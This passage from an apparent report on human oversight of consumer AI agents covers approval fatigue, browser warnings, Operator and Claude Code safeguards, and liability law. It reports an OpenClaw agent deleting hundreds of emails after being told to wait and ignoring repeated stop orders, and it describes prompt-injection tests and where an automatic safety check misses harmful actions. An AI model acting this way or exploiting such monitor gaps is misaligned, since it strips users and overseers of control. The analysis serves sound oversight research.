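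Even with better evidence, users still have to work out what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

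In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory tests, but in 23 cases they only repeated a supplied example or made some other general check, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 of the 71 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

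Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop needs confirming with a larger group.

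Participants also improved after the researchers showed them the results of their first three solutions. They fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, though practice may account for part of the improvement. Consumers rarely get such feedback, and may learn that approving a deletion was a mistake only when they need the file again.

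## Browsers and AI agents that stopped asking

Users ignored prompts from web browsers long before they ignored prompts from AI agents. Browser makers rewrote the warnings, which helped, and for some sites they stopped giving users a choice.

### Certificate warnings

When a browser opens a secure connection, it checks the site's certificate, a digital document that identifies the site and comes from an issuer the browser trusts. The check fails if someone on the network is impersonating the site to read or change what the user sends. It also fails if the site's owner has let the certificate expire or set up the server badly. The browser usually can't tell an attack from a mistake, so it shows a warning and lets the user decide.

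Novices know little that would help them judge a browser's certificate warning. The threat comes from the network, so a well-informed user would consider how far they trust, say, a café's wifi and whether the site normally works. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) cites interviews in which six non-experts said they could ignore such a warning on a bank's site because banks have good security. But a bank is unlikely to have a faulty certificate, so a warning there is more likely to mean an attack.

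In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 33.0% of Firefox's. For warnings about sites that spread malware or steal passwords, the rates ranged from 7% to 23%.

Many certificate warnings were false alarms, and the researchers could not count them, so the 70.2% is not an error rate. Warnings about malicious sites were almost always right. Chrome users also paid some attention to what the certificate warning said. They clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, but 57.4% of those about an expired certificate.

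Firefox required three clicks to proceed past a warning and Chrome required one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks explain much of the gap. In Firefox, 84% of people who made the first two clicks also made the third. A more likely factor is that Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site and proceeded to a second site nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The repeated warnings may also have led Chrome users to pay less attention to later ones.

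Google then redesigned Chrome's warning. To help users understand the danger, Felt and colleagues cut the technical terms and lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. But in 7,537 short survey responses, understanding remained low for both the new text and the warnings in four existing browsers. The new design also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the way to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". After Google released it, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

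People followed the design without understanding the threat, much as a bystander follows an AED's instructions. That is useful when the recommended choice is nearly always right. But the blue button must also have turned people away from harmless sites, and users still ignored 38% of the warnings.

### Blocking without an override

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), an internet standard from 2012, lets a website remove the user's choice to continue past a security error. The site tells the browser to use only secure connections for a stated period, such as 90 days. If the certificate check fails during that time, the browser ends the connection and offers no way to override the error. Hodges and colleagues call this "no user recourse" in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*. The user can only wait and try again, as with a server fault.

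By 2013, users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's, according to Akhawe and Felt. Chrome came with a built-in list of protected sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter.

A hard block was acceptable here largely because the site's owner had chosen it. The owner knows whether the certificate should work, can repair it, and loses visitors when it fails. But false crash alerts mainly burdened emergency services, which could not fix the detector.

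The user also had almost nothing to contribute, because personal preferences don't help to show whether a certificate is genuine. Blocking a genuine site by mistake usually causes only a delay, although that could matter to someone who urgently needs to reach their bank. If the user wrongly clicks through to a fake site, an attacker could steal the cookie that keeps them logged in and use their account.

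Some legitimate exceptions can be arranged in advance. A company that issues its own certificates can install them on its employees' computers so that its internal sites pass the check. Hodges and colleagues also suggest that server software leave the rule off until someone deliberately sets a duration, so a site doesn't accidentally lock out its visitors.

HSTS doesn't protect a browser's first visit to a site unless the site is on the built-in list, because the browser hasn't yet received the instruction. It also doesn't stop a fake bank site that has its own valid certificate.

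Browsers still ask about less clear-cut risks, but Google has tried to keep the questions rare. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, October 2025) announced that Chrome would ask before a user's first visit to any public site without a secure connection, starting with a version due in October 2026. In 2015, only 30–45% of page loads in Chrome were secure, so users would have seen this question very often. By about 2020, the figure was 95–99%. In a trial of the new setting, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, partly because Chrome did not ask again about insecure sites the user visited regularly.

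### Four treatments of an agent's action

An agent that sorts email or shops can reach several risky steps in one task. When OpenAI released its web-browsing agent Operator in January 2025, it classified tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. The *Operator System Card* (2025) in effect sets out four ways of handling them.

| Treatment | What the agent does | Examples |
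|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Acts without asking | Searching for shoes, opening the shop's checkout page |
| Confirm | Asks before the final step | Buying the shoes, sending an email, deleting calendar events |
| Require the user to watch | Pauses when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page | Working in an email account |
| Refuse | Declines the task | Trading stocks, making bank transactions |

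In tests covering 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. It refused 94% of the high-risk tasks that OpenAI wanted it to decline. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, asked for confirmation 91% of the time, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes as an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For the most serious actions, the rate was 100% for payments and changes to document permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

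An AI agent's refusals are less reliable than a hard block such as HSTS, which a browser applies by a fixed rule, because they depend on the model recognising the kind of task. ChatGPT agent declined 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for a later version of Operator.

OpenAI also ran Operator without these safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, and found 13 troublesome errors. Eight were reversible within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious: an email sent to the wrong person, two cases of removing labels from many emails at once, a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

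OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. The agent asked for confirmation 92% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often users then noticed the mistake. If they caught about 60% of the mistakes they were asked about, the rate at which ordinary people caught overreach in Yan's experiment, confirmations would prevent only about 55% of all such mistakes.

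The true figure would depend on the error. A user who sees the recipient's name or the reminder's date can check it against what they know. To catch a mistake with the labels, the user would need the prompt to show how many emails the action affects. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to delete all emails with a certain label, and Operator selects them and asks whether to proceed. Since the user has just requested the deletion, the question helps only if Operator has selected the wrong emails and the user looks closely enough to notice.

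When an agent requires the user to watch, it pauses if nobody is there, which is a sensible default. But it can check only that the user is present and active, and people who supervised recordings of Operator often missed what was on the page. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, tasks usually take 5 to 30 minutes, which is a long time for a beginner to watch for an error they may not recognise.

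Operator also had a separate monitor for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a web page or an email. The monitor caught all but one of 77 attempts and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. When it flagged a screen, it paused the task and asked the user whether to continue. A person who might never have heard of prompt injection therefore had to decide how to respond to a likely attack.

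As of June 2026, ChatGPT agent still asked users to confirm some actions, required them to watch during others, and refused others. It asked users to take over the browser to enter passwords, and it took no screenshots while they typed. Its help page advised users to avoid vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything" and to stop a task immediately if anything seemed suspicious. A novice can easily follow the first piece of advice, but following the second requires being able to tell what is suspicious.

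What the agent does when the user doesn't answer also varies within the product. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of agents, notes that the agent needs the user's input for some actions, such as checking out a shopping cart, but sometimes goes ahead if the user doesn't answer a request for feedback. A user who has seen it wait before a purchase could wrongly assume that it always waits.

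### Replacing the prompt with an automatic check

Anthropic went further and replaced most prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automatic check. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had also, at some point, bypassed the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

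Most commands are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. It is more revealing that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Some of them probably just wanted a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users caught mistakes. But a plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want, and they evidently did.

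To measure catch rates, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Once in each session, the text of an approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic check.

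| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason they caught so few, because they approved more than four in five even at the start. Differences between testers may also explain part of the decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who had got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the quickest to click.

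The study probably makes human review look worse than it is. The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment, with none of their own files at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real damage. Yan's participants caught far more overreach when prompts used everyday words, so 13.6% isn't a general figure for human attention. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that interrupts less can work longer on its own.

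However, these weaknesses would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points. The testers were also professionals, and a consumer would be less likely to recognise a dangerous command.

Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

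### How the check works and what it misses

Claude Code first allows actions that can do little lasting damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the user's project. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of a project, so they can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and anything that sends data elsewhere, go to a separate language model that decides whether to block them.

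This model works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reviews only the actions the first flagged, and reasons before deciding. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the model toward approving an action. It also withholds the contents of web pages and files, where an attacker could have planted instructions. Another program scans that material for such instructions before it reaches the agent.

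If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Some actions, including sending code or passwords to an outside service, are hard blocks that the check should never approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

The second stage also lets more harmful actions through. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the full check missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

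In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to a command that overwrites the project's history, but the check sometimes treated a vague request like this as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the check's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

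Users know more about what they consent to than about any other part of the decision. If someone asks an agent to delete old branches (separate lines of work on a project), the agent could ask whether to delete the copies shared with colleagues too, or only those on the user's own computer. Most people who understood the original request could answer that question.

Outside tests also found attacks that got through. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection, and none succeeded against the newest Claude models with automatic review. This is weak evidence that the check works, because only 0.09% succeeded against those models without it. There is clearer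 evidence that automatic review can help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with OpenAI's own version of automatic review. OpenAI updated that version after the test.

Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code for several of its paid plans in August 2026. In October it announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published data cover only Claude Code, so the case for automatic review in the other apps is plausible but less well tested. A programmer's project usually has a saved history, and many of the dangerous actions are recognisable commands. But consumers also use agents for appointments, purchases and private messages, where the harm may depend on facts that no software has.

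Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and advises people to review important changes themselves. That advice suits an engineer who knows the system and has time to review the changes, but not a one-time operator.

### The agent that didn't stop

The Meta researcher whose deleted emails Yan mentions was Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment. In February 2026 she lost control of OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a small computer in her home. She had asked it to look through her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to the post reproduced by Willison (2026), but the agent began deleting emails anyway.

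At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what was going on. Over the next three minutes she ordered the agent three times to stop, the last time in capitals, but it kept issuing commands. One of those commands included a note to keep going until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the computer and ended all the agent's processes by hand. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

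Yue blamed compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent compresses earlier material to make room. The large inbox triggered compaction, and her instruction to wait for approval disappeared from the compressed version.

Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where the instruction worked. She called moving on to the real one a "rookie mistake", and Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, asked what hope other people have if an AI safety director can't manage. A cautious beginner would also start with a small trial, but it could not reveal a fault that appeared only with a large inbox.

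Her expertise made little difference because she had already done the difficult part, which was to notice the problem while it was happening, understand it and give a clear order. But she lacked causal power, the first condition set by Sterz and colleagues, until she reached the computer.

### Stop and undo controls

Yue's orders to stop, like her order to wait, were text that the model could lose or disregard. A working stop control, like a reliable approval prompt, has to be built into the software that runs the agent, so that it blocks further commands to the mail account whatever the model does. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent apologised afterwards and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but compaction could erase that promise just as it could erase an instruction.

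People who can give an agent work from a phone also need to be able to stop it from the phone. According to the AI Agent Index, users can pause or stop ChatGPT agent at any time. That agent runs on OpenAI's computers, so if the stop button fails, users can't stop it by shutting down their own.

One press should end everything the agent has started. Yue had to shut down every process on her computer, which many consumers wouldn't know how to do. ChatGPT agent can also repeat a task daily, weekly or monthly, so someone who stops one run needs to know whether the task will start again.

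After the user presses stop, the screen should confirm that the agent has stopped and list what it has already done. Otherwise a frightened user may keep pressing, or walk away while the agent is still working. Stopping halfway can also cause damage, for instance if the agent has removed files from one folder but not yet saved them in another. The software should finish or reverse such a step before stopping the agent.

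Even a perfect button only works if someone notices the problem in time, and an agent can delete emails much faster than a person can read about it. To slow the agent down, the software could pause after the first 20 deletions, show them to the user and wait. The user could then quickly spot a mistake, such as an email from their landlord, that they couldn't have spotted in a request to "clean up the inbox".

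Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done, so the user also needs a way to undo it. The software has to keep deleted items somewhere the agent can't empty, and record which ones the agent removed so that the user can restore those without also restoring years of junk. It must also keep them until the user is likely to notice they're missing. A week may be enough for a shopping list but not for a tax document.

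The ability to undo a change can also replace approval, as it does for the project edits Claude Code makes without asking. Before a command runs that could discard work not yet saved in the project's history, the automatic check examines what would be lost.

Undo would help with only some of Operator's five more serious errors. A record of the emails' old labels would have let the user restore them. The food order might have been reversible for a few minutes, if the restaurant accepted changes. Nobody can reliably take back an email that has reached the wrong person, so the software would have to hold emails briefly before sending them, or show the recipient's name and ask first. The medication reminder is easy to correct, but only if the user notices the wrong date before missing a dose.

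## The law: who can be made responsible for oversight

Stop and undo controls cost money, and a company has less reason to build them if it can blame a customer who lost files for clicking "allow". Laws differ in how far they let a company shift responsibility to an untrained user. Some set rules for supervision in advance, while others determine who pays or faces prosecution after something goes wrong.

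### The AI Act's missing overseer

The main oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring or sorting emergency calls, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

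Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. Few one-time operators could do much of this beyond pressing the stop button.

Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 3 excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity from the definition of deployer. A clinic's duty to find a competent overseer for a high-risk triage tool therefore does not apply to a parent who uses the same tool at home.

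Exempting the parent is reasonable, since a legal duty wouldn't give them medical knowledge. But the Act leaves a gap when a consumer is the only person present, because it doesn't assign oversight to anyone else.

The provider still has a duty under Article 14, which makes no exception for home use, covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and lets the provider build safeguards into the system. A company that sells a high-risk system to consumers should therefore have to make oversight workable for a beginner or reduce the risk another way. But the detailed list of abilities applies to people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and only deployers have to assign anyone. The Act's definition of "instructions for use" also refers to information for the deployer. A provider could argue that the list doesn't cover consumers, and no court has had to decide this because these rules don't apply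 yet.

It is also unclear how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that no clear standard exists for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. The boundary of the consumer exemption is uncertain too, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) cites it as one that needs careful interpretation. Someone who rents out a spare room and uses an AI agent to answer guests might or might not be exempt.

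Most consumer agents probably fall outside Article 14, because tidying an inbox or booking a trip is not a high-risk use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience. Article 2 leaves AI in cars and aircraft mostly to the laws for those products, so Article 14 would not directly protect a passenger who relies on AI to land a plane.

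The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the amended Article 113, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). This disclosure doesn't help users judge the chatbot's answers. The Act's separate duty to support AI literacy covers a company's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, but not its customers.

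### A person in a car that drives itself

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* limits the legal responsibility of a person in a vehicle while it drives itself. The "user-in-charge" is someone sitting where they could take control of an authorised vehicle while its self-driving feature is on. If the vehicle runs a red light, that person commits no offence. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

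The user-in-charge must take over when the vehicle signals them to. If they haven't done so by the end of a set period, they normally lose their immunity, unless the offence results from the vehicle breaching certain conditions of its authorisation. They are also responsible for unpaid tolls, for where the vehicle is parked if they leave it, and for tampering with it so that it drives itself where it shouldn't. The immunity doesn't cover their own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user could still commit an offence.

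Responding to a clear request is much easier than watching the road for an hour in case the software makes a mistake. The user-in-charge still has to be able to drive, so they are better prepared than a one-time operator. For vehicles that carry only passengers, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the journey, so safety doesn't depend on the passengers.

A practical weakness of the protection is that the person has to prove in court that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. They would probably need the vehicle's own records to do so. These sections were not in force when the Act passed, and in June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

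### Defibrillators: evidence before sale, protection afterwards

In September 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dropped the prescription requirement for Philips' HeartStart Home Defibrillator, on evidence that laypeople could use it. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require a company to show, before selling an agent, that ordinary users catch the mistakes they are expected to catch when approving its actions.

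Evidence that people can use a device doesn't show that it will save lives. In a trial that Gust Bardy and colleagues published in 2008, about half of 7,001 heart patients received an AED for their home. Over roughly three years, 6.4% of those with an AED died, compared with 6.5% of the others. Most of the deaths were not witnessed cardiac arrests at home, so the AEDs had few chances to help.

A device that is easy to use can still fail. In 2015, after about 72,000 reports of AED failures in under ten years, the FDA announced that manufacturers would have to go through its stricter approval process.

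Good Samaritan laws address rescuers' fear of being sued by protecting people who help in an emergency. Under the US Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000, someone who uses an AED in a "perceived medical emergency" is immune from civil liability for harm that results. The word "perceived" extends the immunity to a bystander who reasonably but wrongly believes that the patient's heart has stopped. The immunity excludes gross negligence and reckless or wilful misconduct, and it doesn't cover health professionals acting within their job.

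The federal law fills gaps in the states' own protections. It also protects whoever acquired the AED, unless the harm resulted from, for example, their failure to maintain it. It doesn't give the manufacturer this immunity. A weaker 2015 law in England and Wales requires courts to consider whether a person was acting heroically in an emergency.

This division suits a one-time operator. The bystander can act without a lawyer's advice, and the people who can inspect or improve the device keep their duties. But the law can reduce a bystander's hesitation only if they know about it, and they could learn about it from a sign on the cabinet.

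Someone whose AI agent has deleted their own photographs needs compensation. Immunity is of little use to them, because nobody is going to sue them.

### Defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, although a software update that substantially changes a product can bring it under the new rules.

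The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It doesn't count information as one, so it's unclear how the directive applies to health chatbots. If a chatbot tells someone with a brain haemorrhage to lie down, a court would have to decide whether the software was defective or the user had simply received wrong information. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so if a freely shared agent deletes a consumer's files, the consumer may have no claim against its developers.

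A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, including some misuse. One of the directive's examples is a machine operator who loses concentration. A warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer also cannot use contract terms to exclude liability to an injured person.

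These provisions weaken the defence that the user clicked "allow". Anthropic has published evidence of approval fatigue, so a company in the same market would find it hard to argue that inattentive approval was unforeseeable. But not every ignored prompt is evidence of a defect, and a claimant couldn't prove one just by pointing to a competitor's safer product, such as one with an undo button.

The directive treats a bystander's mistake differently from a consumer's. If a defective AED and a bystander's error together injure a patient, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient, because the bystander is a third party. The same applies when an attacker exploits a security flaw in an agent. But a person who approves the deletion of their own files is both the operator and the victim, and a court may reduce or refuse compensation if they were at fault. The directive's example of such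 fault is failing to install an update. It doesn't settle whether approving a prompt without reading it would count, so the same lapse of attention could both help show that a product was defective and reduce its owner's compensation.

Many of the losses an agent can cause fall outside the directive altogether.

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photographs that have no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
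| Deletes photographs that the user can restore for free | Usually not, because there may be no material loss |
| Deletes files that the user also needs for work | No |
| Books the wrong hotel or buys unwanted insurance | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Sends a private message to the wrong person | Not for the breach of privacy alone, though other laws may help |

None of the seven kinds of overreach in Yan's experiment would clearly qualify under the directive, since the only thing deleted was a work timesheet. The directive is therefore much better suited to defibrillator failures than to agents that overspend.

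A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, a court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence it has to disclose, if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a breach of Article 14 might count as breaking such a rule. The oversight duty would then have some value for consumers, even though the Act names no overseer for them.

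### Agents that spend money

For purely financial losses, consumers have to rely on contract and consumer law. Guidance on AI agents has begun to appear, including *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published in March 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a business is responsible for what its agent does as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A shop therefore remains responsible if its software wrongly refuses a refund.

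RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* explains that the guidance is not legally binding and addresses businesses that use agents to deal with customers. It doesn't set rules for agents that act for buyers. But a company that sells a shopping agent has its own customers, so the general duty not to mislead consumers should cover what it tells them about the agent's reliability. Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes a CMA research paper on how increasingly autonomous agents could affect consumers and markets.

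Older laws help answer whether a buyer must honour an AI agent's purchase. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The Act lets people avoid being bound by some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if that system gave them no chance to correct the error. This covers someone who types 100 instead of 10, but it does not clearly cover someone whose own AI agent makes the same mistake.

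In the EU and the UK, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so the buyer's last protection against an unwanted booking may be the question the agent asks before it pays.

### Blaming the nearest person

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can be blamed even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's 2019 paper discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts put much of the blame on the operators even though a misleading indicator light had led them to believe that an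 open valve had closed.

More recently, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software failed to identify the woman correctly as she crossed the road, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

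The case supports Elish only in part. The driver had been looking at a phone and, unlike a one-time operator, had training and was paid to watch the road. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. A few well-known accidents show that putting a person in the loop can give a company someone else to blame, but they can't show how often the wrong person is blamed.

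The opposing view is that people who choose to delegate should bear some of the responsibility. An employer is responsible for an employee's mistakes at work, partly because the employer chose to use that person and benefits from the work. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of care. A consumer who gives an agent access to a bank account also chooses to take a risk, and often knows better than the developer what a mistake would cost. If users never bore any loss, some would delegate carelessly, and companies might raise prices or refuse useful tasks.

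This is a good argument for holding users to the choices they understand, but not for making them responsible for catching every error afterwards. An employer can interview, train and dismiss an employee, and can insure against damage the employee causes. A consumer can do little of this with an agent, and may have only a file name and two buttons to judge by.

British law on self-driving cars separates the decision to delegate from the supervision that follows. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer generally pays when a car causes an accident while driving itself. But the insurer owes the person in charge nothing if the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate.

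If the same division applied to AI agents, Summer Yue would be responsible for connecting OpenClaw to her real inbox, but not for the agent losing her instruction to wait or failing to stop when she told it to.

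## When asking the user is worth it: a worked calculation

For every risky action, a company has to decide whether its agent should act alone, ask the user or refuse. The best choice depends on how likely harm is and how well the user can tell a harmful action from a legitimate one. A short calculation illustrates this. Its error rates come from experiments, but the size of the loss is an assumption, so it is not an established test.

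The comparison between acting, asking and doing nothing dates from the 1990s. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut opened the calendar if the chance was high, did nothing if it was low, and asked if it was in between. People know whether they want a meeting, so their answers were usually reliable. When an agent asks about a shell command, the user may answer wrongly, and the calculation has to allow for that.

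### Three choices and their value

The calculation uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the proposed action is harmful.
- L is the loss if a harmful action runs.
- C is the benefit of a legitimate action.
- d is the user's catch rate.
- f is the user's wrong-rejection rate.
- a is the cost of asking, including the user's time and any delay.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act alone | (1 − p)C − pL |
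| Ask | (1 − p)(1 − f)C − p(1 − d)L − a |
| Refuse | 0 |

Asking beats acting alone when pdL is greater than (1 − p)fC + a, meaning that the harm the user prevents outweighs the value of the legitimate actions they reject plus the burden of asking. Asking beats refusing when (1 − p)(1 − f)C is greater than p(1 − d)L + a, meaning that the value of the legitimate actions the user approves outweighs the harm they miss plus the burden of asking.

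If asking costs nothing, the first condition requires the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), to be above fC/(dL), and the second requires them to be below (1 − f)C/((1 − d)L). Both can hold only if d is greater than f. If a user rejects 45% of both harmful and legitimate actions, their answers don't help distinguish the two, but a user who rejects 45% of harmful actions and only 8% of legitimate ones can be worth asking.

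When asking does have a downside, a, the gap between d and f has to be large enough to outweigh it. The user's answer adds most when acting alone and refusing are equally good, which happens when p is C/(C + L). The gain from asking is then (d − f)CL/(C + L), before subtracting a. When the loss is much larger than the benefit, this is close to (d − f)C. If a is larger than this maximum gain, the system should never ask.

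### When harm costs 100 times the benefit

Suppose a legitimate action is worth $1 to the user, a harmful one costs $100, and asking is free. The table covers 1,000 proposed actions and uses the error rates that Hossain and colleagues measured for their conventional prompt and their best prompt.

| Harmful actions per 1,000 | Act alone | Ask with the conventional prompt | Ask with the best prompt | Refuse |
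|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $899 | $861 | $833 | $0 |
| 10 | −$10 | $358 | $608 | $0 |
| 50 | −$4,050 | −$1,879 | −$393 | $0 |

With one harmful action in 1,000, asking loses money because users reject too many legitimate actions. With 50 in 1,000, even the best prompt lets through more harm than the legitimate actions are worth. For all four prompts in the experiment, the break-even formulas give the range of harmful-action rates in between, where asking is worth it.

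| What the prompt showed | Catch rate (d) | Wrong-rejection rate (f) | Asking is best when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description (the conventional prompt) | 45.0% | 8.3% | 0.18% to 1.6% |
| The exact details as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 0.18% to 2.0% |
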